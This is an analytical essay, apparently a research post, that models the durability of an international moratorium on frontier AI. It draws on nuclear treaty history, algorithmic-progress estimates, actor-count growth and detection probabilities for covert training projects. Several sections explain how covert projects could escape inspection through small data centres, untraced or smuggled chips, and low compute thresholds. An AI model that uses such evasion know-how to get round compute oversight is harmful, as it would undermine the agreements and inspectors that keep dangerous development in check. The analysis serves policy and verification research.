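It isn't even clear how much the treaty itself helped. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The effect is hard to measure mainly because states choose whether to join. Some members never wanted a bomb and gave up nothing by signing. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then made it harder to get. A third group joined under one government and regretted it under the next. All of them have reason to claim they never wanted a bomb, so we can't tell from membership data whether the treaty restrained states or attracted those that wouldn't have built one anyway.

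Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) made the most serious attempt to correct for this. According to CSIS, they estimated each country's probability of ratifying the NPT, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Unmeasured differences between the groups could still bias the result, but they would have to be quite large to reverse its direction.

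The ratio between these figures, nearly six to one, is more useful than either figure alone. If each of today's 190 or so members had a 1.14% chance of starting a bomb programme every year, about two would start annually, far more than have done so. The estimate describes matched states under particular statistical assumptions, not the whole membership. But a sixfold reduction is a plausible upper guess for how much a well-inspected treaty cuts attempts, and the lower guess is no effect.

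The selection problem will affect an AI moratorium too. Most of its early signatories would be states with no prospect of building frontier AI, so a decade of compliance by them would be very weak evidence that the hazard is low.

### Do agreements get safer with age?

If old agreements are less likely to be breached than new ones, a long halt has a better chance of holding than a constant hazard implies. The NPT's history offers some support for this. India's test in 1974 led the main nuclear suppliers to agree on export controls, and the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led to stronger inspection powers. France and China, which had stayed out for two decades, joined in 1992. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which most experts had thought unlikely. Hymans wrote in 2013 that fewer states were engaged in suspicious nuclear activity than ever before, despite a long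 series of shocks that should have encouraged such activity.

Experts have also tended to underestimate the treaty's durability. American intelligence agencies judged in 1982 that the nonproliferation regime was clearly in trouble, and in 1985 they said only that it had "at least a reasonable chance" of surviving another decade. Forecasters who expect an AI halt to collapse within ten years may be making the same error, though one treaty is weak evidence of a general bias.

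A simple test of whether the hazard has changed is to split the NPT's 56 years in half and count the new nuclear states in each half. India, South Africa and Pakistan had a bomb by the late 1980s, in the first half, and North Korea tested one in 2006, in the second. This is only weak evidence that the hazard fell, because a constant hazard would put at least three of the four events in the first half 31% of the time.

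The result also depends on how we date Pakistan's acquisition of nuclear weapons. Pakistan probably had usable weapons by the late 1980s but first tested them in May 1998, two months into the second half. If we go by tests, each half has two cases and the trend disappears. Montgomery and Sagan warned about this fragility.

More data from one treaty wouldn't soon show whether its hazard is falling. Detecting a halving of the hazard between the first period and the second, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, would take about fifty events. Pooling many treaties would supply that many, but it would also introduce a bias. Even if each agreement's hazard stays constant, the group will seem to get safer with age because the weakest agreements fail first.

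Agreements have often faced their greatest danger at an age set by their own text. The NPT's original term was 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to keep it. New START reached its expiry date in 2026 and lapsed. An agreement with no expiry date avoids this particular danger, but it is harder to get governments to sign one.

On this evidence, it seems best to start with a hazard that doesn't depend on the agreement's age and to try a falling one as a variation. For the same average, a falling hazard makes the opening years riskier. If the NPT's hazard of collapse averaged 0.9% a year but halved midway, it was about 1.2% in the first half and 0.6% in the second, and a new moratorium would start at the higher figure.

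### What doesn't carry over from the bomb

The two cases differ most in how much money and effort a breach takes. To make a bomb, a state needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either still takes a large industrial effort. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) attribute the low odds of undetected proliferation since the Cold War to this difficulty and to the visibility of the plants. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium.

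Hymans finds that nuclear bomb projects became slower, though he acknowledges that some things got easier as most of the original scientific secrets came out and a black market in sensitive equipment grew. He counts seventeen serious projects. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about seventeen years.

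The treaty record comes from decades in which the obstacles to cheating stayed roughly constant. In AI, if the number of training operations needed for a fixed capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 59,000 in ten years. We can therefore use the treaty record to estimate the hazard at the start of an AI halt, but not in its thirtieth year.

Even the nuclear figures may be going out of date. Allison and Herzog argue that AI could replace some of the expertise that bomb projects have lacked, and that it improves quickly and continuously, while inspectors tend to get better tools in bursts after a crisis. On their index, detection has a comfortable lead today, and they simulate how fast that lead might shrink. They describe the index as a way to structure the analysis, not a forecast. Montgomery is less worried. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of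 Emerging Technologies*, he argues that new technologies, like earlier ones, don't help or hinder proliferation by themselves.

Hymans blames the slowdown more on mismanagement than on the NPT, whose inspections were feeble until the early 1990s. Most of the later projects took place in countries where political leaders could easily overrule their scientists. The states that failed were richer per head at the start of their projects than the states that succeeded, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failures. If he is right, a big reason for the poor success rate since 1970 is which countries were trying. The countries most likely to build a secret superintelligence, at least early in a halt, have strong technical institutions and thousands of experienced AI researchers. Their odds of success would probably be closer to those of the first seven bomb projects.

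The temptation to defect is also different. Hymans thinks the bomb is useless for almost all military purposes, which limits its appeal. Advanced AI would be useful for nearly everything, and companies as well as governments want it. On the other hand, a leader who believed that superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else would have a reason to abstain that no bomb-maker ever had. Nobody knows how many leaders would believe this in year fifteen of a quiet moratorium. The AI Futures Project also says its proposed deal would be a much bigger undertaking than the historical agreements one might compare it with.

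We can allow for all this in the Gamma-Poisson update by counting each past year as less than a full year of evidence. The five agreements above had two events in 162 agreement-years. Suppose for illustration that a year of treaty history is worth a quarter of a year of experience with an AI halt. The evidence is then half an event in 40.5 years. With the Jeffreys prior, the mean hazard rises from 1.5% to 2.5% a year, and the central 90% interval widens from 0.35–3.4% to 0.1–7.4%.

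That range is an illustrative starting hazard for open collapse. The 6.3% a year implied by the Plan A commenter's guess about politics falls near the top of it. The possibility of a secret project reaching superintelligence would add little to the hazard in the first year, because even the successful bomb projects took several years, and a project running on hidden chips would probably start slowly too.

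## How falling costs enlarge the number of capable actors

A hazard drawn from past treaties covers only the start of a halt. To go further, we need to model how the danger from secret projects grows as training gets cheaper. That begins with the attempt rate, the expected number of prohibited projects begun each year:

attempt rate in year t = N(C(t)) × q

C(t) is what a prohibited project costs in year t. N is the number of capable actors, meaning those who could pay that cost and have the skill and the chips. q is the yearly rate at which an average capable actor starts a prohibited project.

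The starting cost, C₀, is unknown because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, the chips alone would cost about $300 million to $3 billion. The examples below use an illustrative C₀ of $1 billion.

If the cost falls by the same factor f every year, then

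C(t) = C₀ / f^t

and f is the yearly gain from better algorithms (algorithmic progress) multiplied by the yearly gain from cheaper computing (hardware price-performance). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the hardware trend at about 1.3x a year, citing Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Algorithmic progress is faster and much harder to measure.

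### How fast algorithms have improved

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. MIRI's draft agreement relies on this trend. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei and about 3x based on the falling price of using open models.

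More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) on a single scale, then estimated how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same point on it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft, used a more direct method. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached that score with the least compute to date and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores.

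Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, reviewed the whole set in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is now 10x a year, though he warns that this guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95% interval, updated data) |
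| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x (95% intervals across model families) |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval) |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x (80% interval) |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap arises because Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Catching up is easier because these developers know the goal is reachable and can train their own model on the stronger one's outputs, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the model it was distilled from, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to copy, could be slower.

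For a moratorium, the frontier rate is probably the better guide. Ho points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without enabling higher ones, so a covert project can't use it to get a superintelligence that nobody has built. The catch-up rate would matter far more if someone trained a dangerous model shortly before the halt or during it.

A leak of a trained model would be worse still, because whoever obtained it would not have to pay for training. According to Barnett, a model that took thousands of chips to train can run on a handful, and the files for the largest open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

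The data are also poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so comparisons over long periods rest on few models. Scher's lines range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall a year, depending on the score. The main method in the *Rosetta Stone* paper relies on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama family, as Scher points out in reply. The 2024 estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

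A critic commenting on Scher's post raised two more problems that make training look more efficient than it is. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and newer "reasoning" models need less training compute partly because they use more compute each time someone runs them. The critic still agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up and expected roughly a 13-fold fall on Scher's measure over the following year.

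### Why the trend can't simply continue

Over a few years, the difference between 3x and 10x changes when a given project becomes affordable. Extrapolating either figure over a few decades gives absurd results. The next table shows how the cost of the illustrative $1 billion project would change.

| Yearly fall in cost (f) | Cost after 10 years | Cost after 20 years | Cost after 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
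| 1.1x | $386 million | $149 million | $22 million |
| 1.3x | $73 million | $5.3 million | $28,000 |
| 2x | $1 million | $950 | under a cent |
| 3x | $17,000 | 29 cents | under a cent |

If the cost of building a superintelligence fell by a factor of three each year, anyone could build one in year twenty for less than a dollar. That rate is the low end of the published estimates and leaves out cheaper chips. Long before year twenty, either progress would have slowed or the moratorium would have failed. A forecaster who uses the same rate for the whole period has therefore assumed that the moratorium fails.

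At 1.3x a year, the cost still falls 190-fold in twenty years and 36,000-fold in forty. A halt could last a generation under this slow trend, but lasting a second would be much harder. The rate of decline matters far more than any other input in the cost calculation. Raising the starting cost from $1 billion to $10 billion, for example, would delay every figure in the 1.3x row by less than nine years.

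### What would keep improving during a halt

All the estimates above come from years when companies spent more and more on research, shared many of their results and trained ever larger models. A halt would stop much of this, so the question is how far f would fall.

The hardware part of f depends on the design of the agreement. MIRI's draft lets chip production continue but requires new chips to go to monitored sites. Chips would keep improving, and some of the improved chips might reach violators through smuggling or a second-hand market. If a stricter agreement froze production, the hardware part of f would drop to 1, or below 1 if scarcity pushed prices up.

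Under a freeze, chips would also wear out. If 10% failed each year (an illustrative rate), 12% of the stock would remain after twenty years and 1.5% after forty. But better algorithms would let each surviving chip do more, and progress of only 11% a year would cancel out the losses. A government planning to cheat could also keep spare chips switched off in storage. If governments instead dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence.

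Knowledge is harder to remove than hardware. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, and the spread of hardware as merely difficult. Published methods and open models would survive on private drives however strict the ban. Practical experience would fade, because some of what engineers know about running huge training jobs has never been written up. That would make the ban harder to breach, but only if the halt lasted long enough for those engineers to retire. A researcher aged 35 at the start of a halt would be 75 after forty years.

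A ban on research could slow new discoveries. Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues think a ban is enforceable partly because so few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They could also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since a novel algorithm would be evidence of illegal research.

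Barnett lists several ways that tracking researchers could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments may not open their classified programmes to foreign inspectors, even if nothing illegal is happening in them. And if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, tracking human researchers won't help much, which is a reason to start a halt before such systems exist.

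The ban would also have to stop rare, large gains in efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. One gain of this size every twenty years would add only about 10% a year to the average rate of improvement. But the cost would fall all at once, perhaps without inspectors knowing, so a forecast built on a smooth curve would miss the most dangerous moment.

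### Progress that depends on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues make the best argument that f would fall sharply. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and found that most of the innovations saved little compute. Together, the changes they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

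They think scale explains most of the difference. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, grew with compute. Extrapolating to the size of 2023 models raised their estimate of total gains to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year. About 88% of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the Transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, both of which bring larger benefits as compute grows. This is close to the 90% that a commenter on Plan A, quoted earlier, attributed to compute-intensive methods.

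The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Algorithmic progress over that period may have come mostly from a few old ideas that paid off more as compute grew, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers what this means for a halt and concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. If only the 12% of progress that did not depend on that growth continued, the rate would fall from 2.1x a year to about 1.09x.

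That figure is probably too low. As Ho notes, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments using at most about 10^18 operations and extrapolated by five orders of magnitude. They didn't test better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress. Ho adds that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. A small team could keep improving its data under a compute cap.

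Scale dependence could also hide danger, because some methods may look useless in small experiments and work well only in large ones. If nobody can legally run a large experiment, nobody will know which methods published during the halt are like this. The first covert project to train a very large model might then find that it needs far less compute than the official estimate.

The AI Futures Project also estimates this slowdown. Its best guess is that a tenfold reduction in research compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development, six times slower. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the current rate of software progress. The estimate is for research done largely by AI, so it is weak evidence about people working under a moratorium. If it did apply to them, one year's progress would take six years,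 so the logarithm of the yearly rate would be divided by six.

| Algorithmic progress before the halt | Slowed 3.5 times | Slowed 6 times | Slowed 8 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x a year | 1.37x | 1.20x | 1.15x |
| 10x a year | 1.93x | 1.47x | 1.33x |

These figures assume that chips stop improving. If the hardware available to cheats improved at 1.3x a year, we would multiply each figure by 1.3, and the middle column would become 1.56x and 1.91x. A ban on research could lower the figures again.

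The plausible range for f during a well-enforced halt therefore seems to be about 1.1 to 2. The examples below use 1.3, an illustrative and slightly optimistic value. Plan A, which lets training continue under a rising ceiling, would probably have a higher f than a full halt. The AI Futures Project would like to know how to encourage algorithms that work only at large scale, since these would help the legal projects but not hidden ones.

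### From falling cost to more actors

Cheaper projects bring in more actors, but how many more depends on how budgets are distributed. A common assumption is that they follow a power law, in which the number of actors able to spend at least C is

N(C) = K × C^(−α)

where K is a constant and α says how quickly the number rises as the cost falls. With α = 0.5, a tenfold fall in cost roughly triples the number of capable actors. With α = 1, it multiplies the number by ten. Substituting the falling cost gives

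N(t) = N₀ × f^(αt) = N₀ × e^(α × ln f × t)

so the number of capable actors grows at a rate of α × ln f a year. For f = 1.3 and α = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.262, or 13% a year. The number doubles about every five years and rises 14-fold in twenty.

We can't observe budgets for illegal AI projects, so we have to estimate α from a proxy, such as GDP for states. About 20 countries have a yearly GDP above $1 trillion, about 70 are above $100 billion, and about 150 are above $10 billion. If we assume, only for illustration, that a government would spend at most 0.1% of GDP on a secret project, then about 20 states could pay for one costing $1 billion, 70 for one costing $100 million, and 150 for one costing $10 million. This gives an α of about 0.54 for the first tenfold drop in cost and 0.33 for the second, so 0.5 is reasonable for states at first but too high later.

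The sizes of American firms follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so each tenfold fall in cost would bring in about ten times as many firms. Very large private fortunes have an exponent above 1. The capable actors would therefore be mostly states and a few giant companies while a project costs a billion dollars, but mostly smaller companies and rich individuals once the cost fell far enough, and α for the whole group would gradually rise. At α = 1 and f = 1.3, the number of capable actors would grow at a continuous rate of 26% a year, or 190-fold over twenty years.

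### Where the growth stops

The formula has no upper limit, but there are fewer than 200 states. Starting from 20 capable states and growing at 13% a year, the count would include all of them in about 17 years. There are far more firms, but most have no AI researchers and no way to hide a computing cluster. A capable actor needs more than money, so a count based on budgets is closer to an upper bound.

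The cost may also have a floor, because a covert project has to pay its staff and keep them quiet however good its algorithms are. For example, fifty researchers costing $300,000 a year each for four years come to $60 million. At f = 1.3, the compute bill for a $1 billion project would fall to that level in about eleven years. If the total cost stopped falling there, the number of capable actors would level off at about four times the starting figure (with α = 0.5). AI assistants good enough to replace some of the staff would lower this floor, and MIRI's draft would leave existing AI systems in use.

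Physical limits don't seem to guarantee that advanced AI needs a lot of compute. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's follow-up post assumes that a human brain runs at about one petaFLOP per second, or 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly what a single H100 can do. On that assumption, a person uses about 6 × 10^23 operations from birth to the age of twenty. That total is below MIRI's proposed ceiling, and the sixteen H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored could reach it in 15 months at their rated speed. The comparison is loose, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, the total leaves out the evolution that produced much of the brain's design, and a twenty-year-old is not a superintelligence. Still, it suggests that intelligence can require little compute for anyone who knows how to build it. The protection is that people don't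 yet know how, and they might slowly learn during a long halt.

### How many would try

Most actors who could build a superintelligence during a halt wouldn't try to. The nuclear record gives a very rough idea of how many would. Hymans, in the study described earlier, counted ten serious bomb projects that began between 1970 and 2013. If about 40 states could have mounted one in that period (an illustrative guess), each had roughly a 0.6% chance per year of starting one. Meyer's finding that motives mattered more than technical capacity also suggests that most capable actors wouldn't try.

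The average can mislead when the number of capable actors is growing. Suppose that one of 20 actors has a 10% chance of starting a project each year and the rest have none, so the average is 0.5%. Adding a hundred small states with no interest in superintelligence would leave the number of attempts unchanged, but the formula would predict six times as many if q stayed at 0.5%. It is safer to estimate q separately for major powers, other states, companies and private groups, and then add up the attempts.

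It isn't clear whether actors who become capable as costs fall would be more or less willing to defect than those who were capable first. A small state may have less use for superintelligence and more to fear from being caught by a great power. But companies were racing to build advanced AI before any halt began, and some founders and researchers would presumably still believe in building it. Private groups also aren't parties to the agreement, so they have no membership to lose.

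A growing number of actors creates another problem, even if all of them mean well. Suppose that building superintelligence during the halt really would be a disaster, and that each actor judges this independently and with some random error. If the truth is two standard deviations away from the point at which building becomes worthwhile, each actor has a 2.3% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. With N actors, the chance that at least one of them does so is

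1 − (1 − 0.023)^N

The chance that at least one actor defects is 37% for 20 actors and 97% for 150. The typical actor judges correctly in both cases, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It applies whenever any member of a group can act alone and the others can't undo the result. The first actor to defect is also likely to underestimate the danger, and may therefore take fewer precautions than the others would have.

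Assuming that errors are independent overstates the curse, because governments read much of the same evidence and would often be right or wrong together. If their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 2.3% however many governments there were. An actor who knows about the curse can also treat the others' restraint as a reason to doubt its own judgement. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend deferring to the group in such cases. A moratorium makes this a rule, but it won't restrain an actor who has no respect for the others' judgement.

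Leaders also change, and each new one makes a new judgment. If leaders stay in office for eight years on average, a 2.3% chance per leader comes to about 0.3% a year, close to the rate from the nuclear record. Both figures are rough, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

### Putting the attempt rate together

Suppose that 20 actors are capable at the start and that each has a 0.5% chance of starting a project each year. That gives 0.1 attempts a year, or one a decade. The next table shows how this rate changes under different illustrative assumptions, all with α = 0.5.

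| Assumptions | Attempts per year, year 20 | Attempts per year, year 40 | Expected attempts over 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f = 1.1, no limits | 0.26 | 0.67 | 12 |
| f = 1.3, no limits | 1.4 | 19 | 144 |
| f = 1.3, at most 150 capable actors | 0.75 | 0.75 | 23 |
| f = 1.3, cost never below $60 million | 0.41 | 0.41 | 14 |

With no growth, there would be four attempts in forty years. The unlimited 1.3x case gives 144, but two-thirds of those come in roughly the last eight years, when the formula puts a project's cost below $250,000. The formula deserves little trust that far out. With a limit on either the cost or the number of actors, the total falls to between 14 and 23 attempts, most of them after the first fifteen years.

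The cost floor brings the 1.3x case nearly down to the 1.1x case, so knowing whether such a floor exists could help a forecaster as much as a better estimate of algorithmic progress. The floor would also be easier to study, since researchers could ask how small a team has ever trained a competitive model and how much of that team's work current AI systems could do.

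## How often a covert project is found in time

A secret project becomes a breach only if nobody stops it first. If a(t) is the attempt rate in year t and d(t) is the detection probability, the hazard from covert projects is

λ(completed system) = a(t) × (1 − d(t))

At the illustrative starting rate of 0.1 attempts a year used above, a 90% chance of detection gives a hazard of 1% a year. If the chance of detection falls to 80%, the hazard doubles to 2%, because inspectors miss twice as many projects. Small changes in a high detection probability can therefore have large effects on the hazard.

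The formula counts every undetected project as a success, so its result is an upper bound. Some of these projects would fail anyway, as many bomb projects did through mismanagement, so a forecaster can multiply the result by the chance that an undetected project succeeds.

### The finding rate and the response window

Whether inspectors find a project in time depends on how fast they find such projects and how long they have. Let m be the finding rate, the chance per month that someone discovers a project that is still secret. Let w be the response window in months. The survival formula applies to a project's secrecy just as it does to a moratorium, so the chance that the project stays secret for the whole window is e^(−mw), and the detection probability is

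d = 1 − e^(−mw)

The next table uses an illustrative rate of 0.2 a month for finding a covert project. At that rate, a project that ran indefinitely would stay secret for five months on average.

| Response window | Detection probability | Missed | Hazard at 0.1 attempts a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 91% | 9% | 0.9% a year |
| 6 months | 70% | 30% | 3.0% a year |
| 3 months | 45% | 55% | 5.5% a year |

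Shortening the window for finding a covert project from twelve months to three raises the hazard of a breach sixfold, even if the number of attempts stays the same. The window may well shorten during a halt, because a project that needs less compute can finish sooner.

Inspectors must also find a project before it finishes, because governments need time to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out. If a project takes twelve months and the response takes three, inspectors have nine months to find it, and the detection probability falls from 91% to 83%.

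Discovering a project early doesn't stop it unless governments act. Inspectors caught North Korea cheating in 1992, but it still tested a bomb in 2006. If governments fail to act on one discovery in ten, the chance of stopping a project falls from 91% to 82%, which doubles the hazard.

A forecaster who uses a rate of 0.2 a month is assuming that inspectors will find covert projects almost thirty times faster than the historical average. The six treaty violations described earlier took about twelve years on average to be discovered, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.007 a month. At that rate, inspectors have a 44% chance of discovering a bomb project that takes seven years, but only an 8% chance of discovering an AI project that takes one. Inspectors might reach 0.2 now, since most of those violations predate modern satellite imagery and strong inspection powers.

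### What inspectors would have to find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) asks which parts of enforcement stop working as dangerous AI needs less compute. It sorts the measures in eight proposals into three sub-problems taken from the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors have to prevent monitored chips from doing prohibited work, keep new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

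They expect monitoring of declared chips to remain effective. It would combine on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared training jobs to check that the results match. If doubts remained, inspectors could cut power to the whole building. Because inspectors would monitor each chip individually, monitoring would become more expensive but still be possible if a violation needed less compute.

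New chips are also fairly easy to control, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could track every chip from the factory to a monitored site, and halt production if tracking failed. A secret factory might become feasible one day, but it would be larger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied.

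Undeclared chips are the weak point in detection. Satellites reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on buildings of that size. A facility a tenth as large has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents has no distinctive features visible from outside.

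Inspectors also have more places to search when the project they are looking for is smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (about 100 H100-equivalents). Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors visit 100 sites a month at random and always recognise a prohibited project. They would find projects at a monthly rate of 100 divided by the number of sites. Within a year, they would find 60% of projects if there were 1,325 sites, but only 4% if there were 30,000. Real inspectors would follow leads instead of choosing at random, but they would also have to consider buildings that aren't on any list of data centres.

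How much this matters depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. MIRI proposes capping training runs at 10^24 operations, while two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would set the cap at 10^27. The next table shows how long one run of each size would take on H100s at half their rated speed.

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Visible to satellites, if nobody is hiding it | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
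| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Yes | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Doubtful | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100 | No | 8 months | 640 years |

If a superintelligence takes 10^27 operations, a covert project needs either a facility that satellites can see or years of computing, so inspectors have a good chance of finding it in time. If 10^24 is enough, a project could finish in eight months at a site that satellites can't distinguish from its neighbours. Both durations cover only the final run, and a real project would also need many experiments, which would allow more time to respond. A requirement that starts at 10^27 and falls 1.3-fold a year would reach 10^24 in 26 years, or in about six years if it falls threefold a year.

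Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments controlled all new chips, inspectors would need to search for undeclared chips only at the start of the agreement. The hidden stock could then only shrink, though better algorithms would let each remaining chip do more.

Their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one open study, in which an image classifier caught every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They don't present the figure as a lower limit on what can be detected, since intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. They can't rule out that a determined effort could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

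They also leave out consumer graphics chips, legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A government that refuses to admit inspectors could defeat the system long before any technical limit did. Their analysis ends at discovery, so it bears on m but not on how quickly governments would respond.

### How much computing power could stay hidden

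Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house about 15% of them and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are probably in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million untraced, or 5% of the total. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

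Governments could trace chips better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records. Some chips counted as untraced may not exist. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that a bookkeeping error inflated its total for other owners by about a million H100-equivalents until April 2026.

The AI Futures Project estimates how much of the world's AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4%, assuming China began preparing a year before a Plan A deal and the United States enforced the deal competently. The estimate covers only the diversion of compute, so inspectors might still discover the covert project later, when it hired people and began training.

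If the hidden share of compute stays the same, a moratorium that starts later begins with a larger hidden stock. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, a 1% share would be about 16 times as large after three years. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's post, its median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

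The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), despite American export controls that bar the sale of the best AI chips there. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sold. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, though both rely partly on the same reporting.

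Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

| Source | Share of world AI compute | What the share covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
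| Koopmanschap and Barten | about 5% (of chips) | Chips that public research might fail to trace |
| Epoch AI | about 3% | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% | Chips that governments would fail to locate under Plan A |
| AI Futures Project | 0.1% to 1.4% | Chips that China could divert before a deal |

Smuggled chips wouldn't necessarily be hidden from a moratorium, because selling them is legal inside China and the Chinese government could declare them on joining an agreement. But by this estimate, 3% of the world's stock crossed a border that the United States was trying to close, so forecasters should be wary of assuming that governments will keep the hidden share below 1%.

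Epoch AI also had to guess what fraction of smuggling is detected. It used a median of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. As an illustration, if the smuggled chips had been in circulation for a year on average, 25% would correspond to a detection rate of 0.024 a month, about an eighth of the 0.2 used above.

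A covert AI project should be easier to find than a single shipment of chips, because it needs many shipments and investigators could notice any of them. If a project needed ten shipments and investigators had an independent 25% chance of noticing each one, they would notice at least one 94% of the time. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, because a smuggler who knows how to get one shipment through can usually do it again.

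### The case for optimism

Besides tracking chips, inspectors may learn of a covert project from the people who work on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing banned research, eight of which target covert projects. It puts whistleblowers first. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this scheme and add asylum for informants and their families.

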